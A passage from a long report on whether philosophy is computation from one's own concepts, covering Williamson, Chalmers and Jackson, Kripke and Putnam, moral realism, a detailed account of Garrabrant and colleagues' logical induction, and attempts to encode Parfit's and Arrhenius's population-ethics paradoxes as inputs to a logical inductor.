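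The lecture does show that the verdict doesn't depend on anything peculiar to imaginary cases, but Chalmers and Jackson could accept that. On their account, the audience observed the facts, Gettier's readers got them from a story, and both groups then applied the same concept. The disagreement is about how people apply it. Williamson thinks the imagination draws on a lifetime's experience of how things go. Chalmers and Jackson could reply that any such experience belongs in G, with the other facts. That reply works for information that someone can write down, but it is less clear that it works for a skill. A person may have learned to recognise ignorance by meeting many ignorant people, without being able to say what they learned.

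### Birds, tiles and a gold ring

Williamson's treatment of Gettier is part of a larger argument that philosophy is not an exceptional subject. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* compares philosophers to ornithologists, who study birds and have no special interest in the word "bird" or our concept of a bird. On Williamson's view, philosophers who work on knowledge likewise study knowledge, and those who work on parts and wholes study the relation between a part and a whole.

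Williamson supports this with two examples. Someone counts 17 tiles along each side of a square floor and concludes that there are 17² tiles, but if they are bad at multiplication, they may not realise that there are 289. When they work it out, they learn something about the floor, and they already understood both numerals. Someone who owns a gold ring may discover that it is made of the element with atomic number 79. Their attention is on the ring throughout, and they come to know an old truth under a new description.

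A commenter on the forum post objected that a part–whole relation is much less obviously distinct from our concept of it than birds are from our concept of birds. The objection has some force because ornithologists can catch a bird and find that it differs from what they expected, but nobody has examined a part–whole relation in this way.

Even if Williamson is right about what philosophy studies, the computation view may survive, because it depends less on whether philosophical questions are about concepts than on whether answering them is more like calculating or more like examining a physical sample. Cole discovered something about a number and learned nothing new about the word "prime", but his result followed from arithmetic that he and everyone else already accepted. Likewise, anyone who had counted 17² tiles could work out that there were 289. The ring is different because nobody could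 have learned that gold's atomic number is 79 just by thinking about gold. Chemists and physicists had to examine some.

Williamson raises a further difficulty. He thinks some verdicts come from mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail. For example, people ignore small differences, which saves them from reclassifying things after every slight change. This makes it seem obvious that a heap with one grain removed is still a heap. But someone who starts with ten thousand grains and applies the principle often enough will have to call a single grain a heap. A person who only computed what followed from this disposition would therefore get a wrong answer. Williamson recommends treating verdicts as natural scientists treat measurements, as useful data that contain errors. He prefers a simple theory that rejects a few verdicts to a complicated one that accommodates them all.

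A defender of the computation view can answer that people are also disposed to correct themselves. Most people who follow the heap argument give up the principle and keep the verdict that one grain is not a heap. If idealized reflection includes such corrections, it need not repeat the error. But Williamson suspects that some shortcuts are common to all humans, as visual illusions may be. If so, universal agreement on a verdict would not show that it was true.

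The forum post also considers what would follow for AI if Williamson were right. An AI that can do the work of the natural and formal sciences should then be able to do philosophy too, because the methods overlap. And if philosophy advances through many small contributions rather than rare flashes of genius, many copies of an AI could work on separate problems at once. The post's writer still thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. In June 2023, Dai had observed that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two don't seem to use very similar methods. He found it suspicious that the same AI techniques would happen to suit both.

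A reply to the post goes further, arguing that philosophy lacks the kind of formal models that science and mathematics have. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Mathematics has logic and set theory. These models are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing close to them. If philosophy is just another science, it is odd that philosophers understand their own methods so much less well than scientists do. A defender of the modelling claim would presumably want to offer logical induction as the missing model, but that requires philosophical questions to be more like the floor example than the ring example, at least once the observable facts are known.

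### Water on another planet

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary words work the way "gold" does. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have had the same thoughts and habits. Yet the Earth person's word "water" referred to H2O and the double's to XYZ. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, a position known as externalism about meaning. Kripke argued that water could not have been anything other than H2O, even though people needed experiments to find this out.

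This is a serious objection to the fixed-answers claim. The two people in 1750 had identical dispositions, but the correct answer to "Is water H2O?" was different for each, and neither could have found it by reflection. If "knowledge" or "good" is like "water", philosophers may be wrong about it for reasons they could never discover that way.

Chalmers and Jackson reply that a concept determines how the answer depends on the facts. The person in 1750 didn't know what water was, but could have worked it out from a full enough description of the liquid in the lakes. If told that the liquid was H2O, they would have concluded that water is H2O, and likewise for XYZ. Both conditionals are a priori, provided that the "if" part contains enough information. "If a glass contains H2O, it contains water" is not a priori, because it leaves out what fills the lakes and falls as rain. Adding that information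 lets a person know the conditional by thought alone.

Kripke's own arguments seem to rely on this ability. Most people know of Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kripke asks us to suppose that a man called Schmidt found the proof and that Gödel stole it. Most readers judge that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, which suggests that the name does not mean "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Chalmers and Jackson point out that readers make this judgement without empirical investigation, by considering how the reference of a name depends on what happened.

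In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers generalises the reply. His scrutability thesis is roughly that ideal reasoning from a limited class of basic truths would yield every truth about the world. His glossary for the book gives a stricter version, in which the conditionals leading from the basic truths to the others are all a priori. The basic truths may use only a small stock of concepts, and Chalmers rules out tricks like coding everything into one enormous number. In the earlier paper with Jackson, the base consists of all the truths of physics, the truths about what every conscious experience is like, the truth that the world contains nothing more than these require, and the truths about who and when the reasoner is.

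Someone's doubt then divides in the same way as the blindfolded person's doubt about the chair, into an empirical part about which situation they are in and a logical part about what to say of it. Take a person in 1750 who has heard of both compounds and wonders whether XYZ is water. Suppose they give these made-up probabilities to three situations:

- The lakes all contain H2O, and XYZ exists only on a distant planet: 60 per cent. In that case XYZ is not water.
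- The lakes all contain XYZ, and H2O exists only on a distant planet: 30 per cent. In that case XYZ is water.
- Half the lakes contain one and half the other: 10 per cent. The person has not worked out what to say about this and is evenly divided.

Their overall confidence that XYZ is water should be:

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35

A chemist now tests the lakes and reports that they are mixed. The person's confidence rises to 0.5, and further chemistry will not change it. They might make progress by asking what they would say about similar cases, such as jade, a name for two different minerals. An ideal reasoner would already have done this reasoning, and would have a confidence of 0 or 1 if the concept settles the matter. Chalmers and Jackson allow that some concepts do not settle what to say in situations very unlike the ones people take for granted. If this is such a situation,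 the remaining doubt is not logical uncertainty.

The division also explains why imaginary cases are useful to philosophers. Gettier stipulates where Brown is and who owns the car, so the reader has no empirical doubt about either.

Chalmers and Jackson admit that this reply may not work for a few basic concepts, possibly including time, because any description rich enough to settle questions about those concepts might have to use them. The conditionals can also differ between people. In Chalmers and Jackson's example, the astronomer Le Verrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife uses it for whatever her husband is looking for. She would need facts about his intentions to tell what the word refers to. Similarly, if a person leaves the meaning of a word to experts, a copy of that person's mind would not be enough to apply the concept.

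*Blocking the A Priori Passage* raises a deeper objection. To derive facts about water from facts about particles, a reasoner needs principles that connect the two. The paper argues that Chalmers and Jackson can't explain where these principles come from without making their position trivial. If having the concept of water includes knowing every such principle, then anyone who has the concept can derive the facts about water. The computation view risks being trivial in the same way. It is informative only if we can describe people's dispositions without first listing the answers those dispositions are supposed to produce.

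### If morality does not depend on us

The 2001 paper explicitly leaves aside evaluative truths, which are a harder case for the computation view than truths about water. Many moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone wants, believes or would come to accept. If they are right, a person could compute the consequences of their values perfectly and still not learn which acts are wrong.

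A man who cares only about his own clan could have consistent values and, after any amount of reflection, still see nothing wrong with robbing strangers. A realist can say that he has reasoned faultlessly from false premises. Similarly, a child who has memorised 7 × 8 as 54 can calculate carefully and still get wrong answers. But the child can discover the mistake by adding up seven eights, whereas the man may have nothing in his outlook that conflicts with his indifference to strangers.

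Jackson's own theory of ethics connects moral facts to our concepts. He starts with mature folk morality, treated as one long theory, and replaces each moral word with a blank. Rightness, goodness and the rest are whatever properties together fill the blanks. On this view, the moral facts need not match what any one person wants, but someone with the concepts and enough information could work them out. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson assumes exactly one set of properties will fit. If folk morality demands so little that at least one set is sure to fit, several may fit, and further computation would then give no reason to pick one of them.

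Other realists would reject the whole approach, because they think no description in non-moral terms settles what is right, however long anyone thinks about it. Chalmers could accommodate them by adding some moral principles to his basic truths. This would save the scrutability thesis but not the fixed-answers claim, because the man who robs strangers doesn't have those principles. He would need to learn them, and he couldn't do that just by calculating from what he already values.

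The difference affects how confident Ana should be. Earlier she was 30 per cent confident that her final verdict would be that the promise binds. If the final verdict settles what she ought to do, then 30 per cent is also her confidence that it binds. Suppose instead that she is a realist and thinks that final verdicts on such questions, whichever way they go, are right 80 per cent of the time. Her confidence should then be:

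0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

Even if she finished reflecting and concluded that the promise binds, she would be only 80 per cent sure. Further reasoning from the same starting points could not remove the remaining 20 per cent of doubt.

A realist may still do moral philosophy in the same way from day to day. Realists also consider cases, notice their verdicts and look for principles that fit, because they have few other ways to proceed. But someone who accepts the fixed-answers claim thinks the verdict at the end of ideal reflection can't be wrong, while a realist regards it as good but fallible evidence.

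A defender of the computation view can fall back on the weaker claim that only the starting points of inquiry are one's own. Ana has to begin with her present concepts, the verdicts she gives and the sorts of argument that persuade her. The conclusions she reaches from them may depend on facts she didn't supply, whether about chemistry or about morality. This means giving up the fixed-answers claim for any question whose answer depends on moral facts independent of her. It also means that someone with an accurate copy of Ana might be able to predict her final verdict without knowing whether her promise binds.

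The weaker claim is hard to deny, but it is also true of ornithologists. They start with their own concept of a bird and their own standards of evidence, yet nobody infers that ornithology consists in computing what they are already committed to. They spend most of their time finding out about birds. If Jackson is right about Gettier's cases, the reader has no such fieldwork to do, because the story supplies the facts and the reader only has to think about them.

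## How does logical induction put probabilities on unproved statements?

Someone who only needs to think about Gettier's story to judge it may still be unsure what to say while they think, just as a mathematician in 1644 could be unsure whether 2^67 − 1 was prime. Hacking and Gaifman showed how such uncertainty could be rational, but not how uncertain people should be. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered what they called a partial solution for mathematics.

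"Logical Induction" starts from the Dutch book argument, under which Mersenne was wrong to pay 90 cents for a ticket on a number that isn't prime, but it uses a weaker standard. Mersenne's prices are at fault only if someone with an efficient method could keep winning money from him without limit while never risking more than a fixed sum. A bookmaker who happened to know the number's factors could still take Mersenne's 90 cents, but he would win nothing more, so that loss alone doesn't put the prices at fault.

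### Proofs, prices and traders

The theory needs a source of proofs, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. It is a program that prints a finite list of sentences every day, without end. The list for day n, called D_n, contains everything in the previous day's list and perhaps some additions. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof at most n characters long. One can also picture a community of mathematicians who send machine-checked proofs to a central database. A "day" is only a numbered step, and later days may take far longer than early ones.

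The reasoner's opinions form a market, which is a sequence P_1, P_2, P_3, ... in which P_n gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on day n. The prices must be fractions, and a program must be able to compute all of them. If P_n(A) = 0.75, the reasoner is 75 per cent confident of A on day n and will buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth a dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false.

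The market is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner fills in one column of prices a day. Writing the prices out separates what the reasoner already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know straight away that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of seventeen ones is.

A trader is a program that places orders each day to profit from these prices. The number of steps it takes to prepare its orders on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. This is a common definition of an efficient computation, although the theory would also work with a stricter one. The orders can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices, so a very small change in a price can make only a small change in an order.

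For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", which is true in exactly the same cases. If A costs 50 cents and "not not A" costs 60, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for five cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for six. The two holdings cancel out whether or not A is true, so the trader gains a cent. As the prices move closer together, its orders shrink towards zero, as continuity requires. This trader doesn't need any information about what A means.

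### Beating the market

To tell whether a trader is doing well, we need to value its shares before we know which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as any way of marking every sentence true or false. We can call a world plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything in D_n as true. Plausible worlds are much like Hacking's personally possible situations. A world in which 2^67 − 1 is prime remains plausible until the deductive process has listed enough sentences to rule it out.

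In each plausible world a trader has a definite net worth. This is its cash, which may be negative, plus a dollar for each share it holds in a sentence that is true in that world, minus a dollar for each such share it has sold. Write T_i for the trader's purchases, sales and payments on day i, and W(…) for their value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the numbers

W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

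never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market of this kind is a logical inductor.

A trader can win even if the deductive process never settles the sentences the trader bets on. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B on its own. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase.

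*Market Logic I*, a later post on LessWrong, summarizes the theory as "build a prediction market". It adds that the prices come to resemble ordinary probabilities only because the theory assumes classical logic, which it does by allowing bets on every combination of sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not".

### A trader who buys at 40 cents

Suppose a program takes a whole number, runs for a long time and then outputs 0, 1 or 2. It does this for every number, but no proof covers all the numbers at once. Let S_n be the sentence "given the number n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are quick to write down, and each can be proved, slowly, by running the program on n and recording the steps. Suppose the proof of each S_n arrives on day 10n, and the market prices S_n at 0.40 until then.

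A trader could buy one share of S_1 on day 1 and wait for the proof. The next day it could buy a share of the sentence whose number matches that day, wait again, and so on. Its net worth in dollars would change like this:

| Day | What happens | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trader buys S_1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | Proof of S_1 arrives | 0.60 | 0.60 |
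| 11 | Trader buys S_11 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 110 | Proof of S_11 arrives | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 111 | Trader buys S_111 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1,110 | Proof of S_111 arrives | 1.80 | 1.80 |

After k proofs the trader has gained 0.60 × k dollars. It never holds more than one unproved share, bought for 40 cents, so its net worth never falls below −0.40 dollars. There is always another sentence to buy, so its gains have no limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

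The market can avoid this only by charging more for S_n on day n itself, because by the time the proof arrives it has already sold the share for 40 cents. A price of 0.90 wouldn't be enough, because a similar trader would gain ten cents on each share, and even the one cent gained at 0.99 adds up without limit. So the price of S_n on day n has to approach 1 as n grows, even though the proofs fall further and further behind. The argument would be the same if the proof of S_n took until day n^n, though the trader would have to wait longer between purchases.

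The trader in the table needs two small changes. The amount it buys must change gradually with the price, so it might buy a whole share at 40 cents or less, half a share at 45 cents and nothing at 50 cents or more. Also, checking whether a proof has arrived may take more time than the trader has that day. It can spread the check over later days, which delays its next purchase but doesn't reduce its profit.

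Garrabrant and colleagues call the general theorem provability induction. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the probability P_n(S_n) approaches 1 as n grows, however hard the theorems are to prove. If the program instead lists sentences that the axioms refute, the probability approaches 0, because otherwise a trader could profit by selling. They compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas, often without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After enough had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

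### How to find prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some market meets the criterion. They do this by giving an algorithm that computes the market's prices.

The algorithm uses a list that includes every efficient trader. The list contains every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. Because the list is infinite, the algorithm uses only the first n traders on day n, running each program up to its time limit. If a program hasn't produced valid orders by then, it counts as placing none.

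Many of these traders would lose money forever, and their losses could cancel out the gains of the good ones. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget. It scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, and it stops a trader from trading once that trader could already have lost its whole budget. No single budget is sure to be large enough for every successful trader, so the algorithm enters each trader many times, with budgets of one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on.

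The algorithm then pools all the orders. It multiplies the kth trader's orders under a budget of b dollars by 1/2^(k+b), so traders further down the list have less weight. With these weights, the pool can never lose more than two dollars in total. If any trader in the pool could make unlimited gains, so could the pool, because any fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is also unlimited. So if the pool can't exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

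To withstand the pool, the algorithm works out how it would respond to any possible set of prices and looks for prices at which it wouldn't trade. Here is a made-up case with one sentence and two traders. At price p, the first trader orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 2 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means a sale. Together they order:

(0.9 − p) + 2 × (0.3 − p) = 1.5 − 3p

This is zero when p = 0.5. At that price the first trader buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4. Whichever of them is right wins money from the other, and the market neither gains nor loses.

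Setting prices is harder with many sentences, because the orders for one may depend on the prices of all the others. The proof uses a rule that takes each sentence's current price, adds the number of shares the pool would buy (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys shares in a sentence only if they already cost a dollar and sells them only if their price is already zero, so it can't profit from either trade.

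These prices may not be exact fractions, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds one at which the pool can't gain more than 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. The most the pool can gain over all the days is then

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

The pool's gains are limited, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The algorithm never uses the meaning of a sentence. If we numbered all the sentences and gave it only reports such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false", it would still assign probabilities to every statement of arithmetic, and the theorems described below would hold for those probabilities.

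### A sentence about its own price

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous rules, which is why traders can't make sudden switches. Without this restriction, some sentences would have no stable price. Kurt Gödel showed how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. One such sentence, X, amounts to "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents".

Suppose X is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, and a trader can buy X below that price and sell it otherwise. At 49 cents X is true, so the trader buys a share worth a dollar. At 50 cents X is false, so the trader sells a worthless share. It therefore trades at a profit whatever the price. But if its orders have to vary continuously with the price, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the algorithm can look for that price. In effect, a continuous trader can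 read prices only to a limited precision.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for an endless sequence of sentences like X, one for each day, the price approaches the figure in the sentences. They illustrate this with a friend who has a brain scanner that measures exactly how confident you are of anything. The friend asks how confident you are that at ten o'clock tomorrow you will be less than 80 per cent confident of this very claim. If you became sure that the claim was true, your confidence would be above 80 per cent, which would make it false. If you became sure that it was false, your confidence would be below 80 per cent, which would make it true. Your confidence would end up so close to 80 per cent that you couldn't tell whether the scanner would show it above or below that figure, and you would think a reading below it about 80 per cent likely.

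### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, just as defenders of the Dutch book argument point to how much follows from their single rule. Many of the proofs, like the 40-cent example, describe a trader who could get rich if the property failed.

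One theorem is that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of A kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining 20 cents each time.

These limits are coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. The probability of every theorem converges to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0, and if A entails B, the limit for B is at least as high as the limit for A. A logical inductor therefore becomes logically omniscient in its probabilities, but only in the limit of infinitely many days.

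Some logical relationships affect the prices much earlier. Suppose an efficient program lists an endless series of trios of sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each trio is true. Eventually, the three prices in each trio add up to about 1 on that trio's assigned day, even if nobody will know for a long time which sentence is true. If they added up to 1.20, a trader could sell all three and be sure of eventually gaining 20 cents.

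Logical induction lets Savage's bettor put a sensible price on a remote digit of π without computing it. Suppose each claim in an endless series is that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits are so far along that no efficient trader can compute them in time. If there is also no efficient way to pick out claims that are true more or less often than one time in ten, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.10. A trader who could buy the claims at 0.08 would gain 0.02 a share on average. Each price goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles the digit.

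The calibration theorem relates prices to how often sentences turn out to be true. It applies to any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list and in which the axioms prove or disprove every sentence. If infinitely many of these sentences are priced at about 80 per cent on their own day, and the proportion of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. People can cheat on this test, for example by giving 80 per cent to some things they are sure of to balance out other mistakes. A stronger theorem addresses this. Under it, if the proportions again converge, no efficient method of selecting sentences will find a group whose prices are too high or too low on average in the long run.

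The proportion of true sentences doesn't always settle down. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster depends on its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A price of 50 per cent is right for each sentence. But if the cluster of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far will be true, and the prices will look much too low.

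Other theorems concern trust in one's later beliefs. In the long run, today's price for a sentence matches the price that the market predicts, on average, for a given later day. A detective who expects to be convinced tomorrow that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already be convinced today. But in their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that matching on average is not the same as trust. Imagine a person who is 50 per cent confident of A and expects to find out the truth but react insanely to it. They think they will end up with confidence 0 if A is true and 1 if A is false. Their expected later confidence is

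0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5,

which matches their confidence today, yet they have no trust in their later self at all.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that A's later price will be above 0.95, then in the long run it gives A a probability of at least about 0.95. The person who expects to react insanely would give A a probability of 0. The theorem makes an exception for sentences like X. If X's price will be exactly 50 cents on the day in question, X is certainly false, and a good reasoner should be able to say so. The theorem therefore slightly blurs its suppositions about later prices, just as the prices that traders read are blurred.

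This kind of trust is hard to get from proofs alone. Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it also can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it only has to be confident in its later prices, not prove that they are right.

The last main theorem is that sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader with a dollar could buy one share when the price reached 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. After ten purchases it would have spent just under a dollar and hold ten shares. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true, and in that world ten shares are worth ten dollars. The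 trader could keep buying for ever without spending more than its dollar, so its plausible gains would have no limit.

This matters for any question that a reasoner's commitments don't answer, which may include the one about Ana's promise. The deductive process will never settle such a question, and the price converges to some value between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees a minimum distance from 0 and 1, which is larger for sentences that a short program can write out, but it doesn't otherwise determine the value.

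It also has an odd consequence for the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2. The price of each S_n on its own day gets ever closer to 1. But the axioms can't prove that the program does this for every number, so the price of the general claim settles below 1, however many instances are true. This falls short of what many people would expect of a good reasoner, which is to become certain of the general claim in the end. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can meet this expectation while also being non-dogmatic, which means avoiding extreme probabilities without proof, and satisfying even a weak form of coherence.

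### Why the guarantees come late

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their theory to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. Its idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is nonetheless common in statistics and machine learning. A computer could in principle run their algorithm, but extremely slowly, because the algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one set of fractions after another. They don't give a running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. They write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

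There is no general way to compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin of error, and return a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any sentence A was a theorem by searching for a proof of A while also checking A's price after the days the program gives for margins of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

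If A is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, so it will eventually be outside one of the margins on a day when a theorem's price would have to be inside. The procedure would therefore always determine whether A is a theorem, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for every sentence of a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. So the waiting-time program can't exist for this algorithm or for any other logical inductor that reasons about such a theory.

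The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day either. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. One could also set every price to 0 for the first million days. A trader might win a lot of money in that time, but only a finite amount, and the criterion forbids only unlimited winnings.

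On an early day, even the prices of closely related statements may be inconsistent. The price of "A and B" might be 0.12 while the price of B is 0.01. The usual formula for the probability of A given B divides the first price by the second, which gives 1,200 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100 per cent.

This makes logical induction closer to Hacking's theory than it first appears. Like Hacking's rules, the criterion would allow Mersenne to be 2 per cent or 99 per cent confident that 2^67 − 1 is prime, since that is one sentence and he had only finitely many days. Only an endless pattern of mispricing violates the criterion. If he priced an endless series of claims at 99 cents and only one in 46 was true, a trader could keep selling him shares and gain about 97 cents on each, on average. So logical induction constrains beliefs before the proofs arrive, but only about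 long series of similar questions, and only eventually.

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues also left open how to direct a logical inductor towards a particular question. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't make the algorithm concentrate on related sentences and has to wait while it assigns probabilities to everything else as well. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a separate program might select what to work on, using a logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be relevant, but they described this as speculation.

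Another open problem is how to reason about impossible suppositions. A mathematician in 1993 could have told you that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would have to exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, we can derive anything from its falsehood, including that 1 = 2, but the earlier answer still seems better. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a logical inductor would probably give sensible answers to such questions while the proof was still a long way off, but they could not prove that it would.

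## How would a philosophical question be written in that form?

A logical inductor takes in a growing list of sentences from the deductive process and produces a price for every sentence in the same formal language. To price "Ana's promise binds her", we have to decide which sentences the language includes, what goes on the list, and what would make a share pay out its dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues did not have to make these choices because they were writing about mathematics, where arithmetic supplies both the language and the list. The three encodings below are this report's own attempts, and they differ mainly in what goes on the list.

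### Principles as axioms

The most direct method is to write a person's principles in logical notation and let the deductive process derive their consequences. Population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist, suits this method because philosophers have already stated many of its principles precisely.

Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, describes a puzzle that he calls the Mere Addition Paradox. It compares three outcomes, given here with made-up numbers for how good each life is:

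- A: one billion people at 100.
- A+: the same billion at 100, and another billion at 50 who live across an ocean that nobody has crossed.
- B: two billion people at 80.

Even a life at 50 is well worth living. Parfit thinks most people accept three claims about these outcomes:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have good lives, and their existence is bad for nobody.
2. B is better than A+. The worse-off people gain 30 each, the better-off lose only 20, and everyone ends up equal.
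3. B is worse than A. There are twice as many people, but all of them are worse off.

The claims can't all be true if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. A is better than B (claim 3), and B is better than A+ (claim 2), so A is better than A+, which contradicts claim 1.

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident of each claim and has not noticed the conflict. If all three claims go on the list along with transitivity, eventually no plausible world is left. The logical induction criterion measures a trader's gains only in plausible worlds, so no trader could make unlimited gains, and any prices would satisfy the criterion. The contested claims therefore have to stay off the list. Transitivity goes on it, and the market prices each contested claim at 0.90.

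At most two of the claims are true in any world that respects transitivity. A trader who sells one share of each takes in

0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 2.70 dollars

and will owe at most 2 dollars, for a gain of at least 70 cents. If the prices stayed there, the trader could repeat the sale every day. The prices must therefore fall by at least 0.70 in total, but they can do so in many ways:

| Someone who cares most about | A+ is not worse than A | B is better than A+ | B is worse than A |
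|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Average welfare | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The best-off people | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| None of these in particular | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Each row adds up to 2, so each of these people is certain that exactly one claim is false, but they disagree about which one. The first person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the false claim is that B is worse than A.

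Parfit noticed the same symmetry without using probabilities. He says we can't reject claim 1 merely because it conflicts with the other two, since the same objection applies to each of them. Anyone who rejects claim 1 must find it believable, apart from the rest of the argument, that the extra people should never have lived.

More principles would narrow the choice. Parfit supports claim 2 with an example of two people, Rich and Poor, who can't communicate with each other. Most of us would think it better to give Poor a large benefit than to give Rich a smaller one. Suppose someone generalizes from this example to the principle that, when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one with more total welfare and less inequality is better. The principle entails claim 2, so claim 2's price must be at least as high. If the principle is priced at 0.95, the prices of the other two claims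 can add up to at most 1.05. But the person could equally well lower the price of the principle.

A more basic problem is that the list holds only certainties, so nobody can enter a confidence of 0.95 or 0.90. Someone could set the first day's prices by hand, but those prices need not have a lasting effect, because the criterion does not depend on the prices from any finite number of days. Transitivity alone neither proves nor refutes any of the three claims, so their prices settle strictly between 0 and 1. The criterion leaves the exact values largely open, so two markets with the same list could end up on different rows of the table.

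The prices for a single paradox also take a long time to satisfy the constraint on their total. They satisfy it sooner, in the theory's sense, for an endless series of paradoxes, which we could make by giving the nth version n billion people in A. The theorem about trios of sentences extends to upper bounds like this one, so for large enough n, the three prices for the nth version would add up to no more than about 2 on day n.

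### Arrhenius's five conditions

Repeating the steps from A to B leads to what Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. For any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. A person might escape the paradox by accepting this. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes that escape harder with a theorem that uses weaker conditions. Roughly stated, they are:

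- Egalitarian dominance: a population of equals is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off than they are.
- Non-extreme priority: giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for one person being slightly worse off.
- Non-elitism: lowering one person slightly can be worth it if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
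- Weak quality addition: adding some number of excellent lives can be at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Arrhenius proves that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five. The last part of the proof goes round a loop:

1. A population of excellent lives and some terrible ones is at least as good as one with fewer excellent lives and some barely good ones, by priority.
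2. That is at least as good as an enormous population of barely good lives, by quality addition with some help from priority.
3. That is better than an equally large population whose lives are all slightly worse, by dominance.
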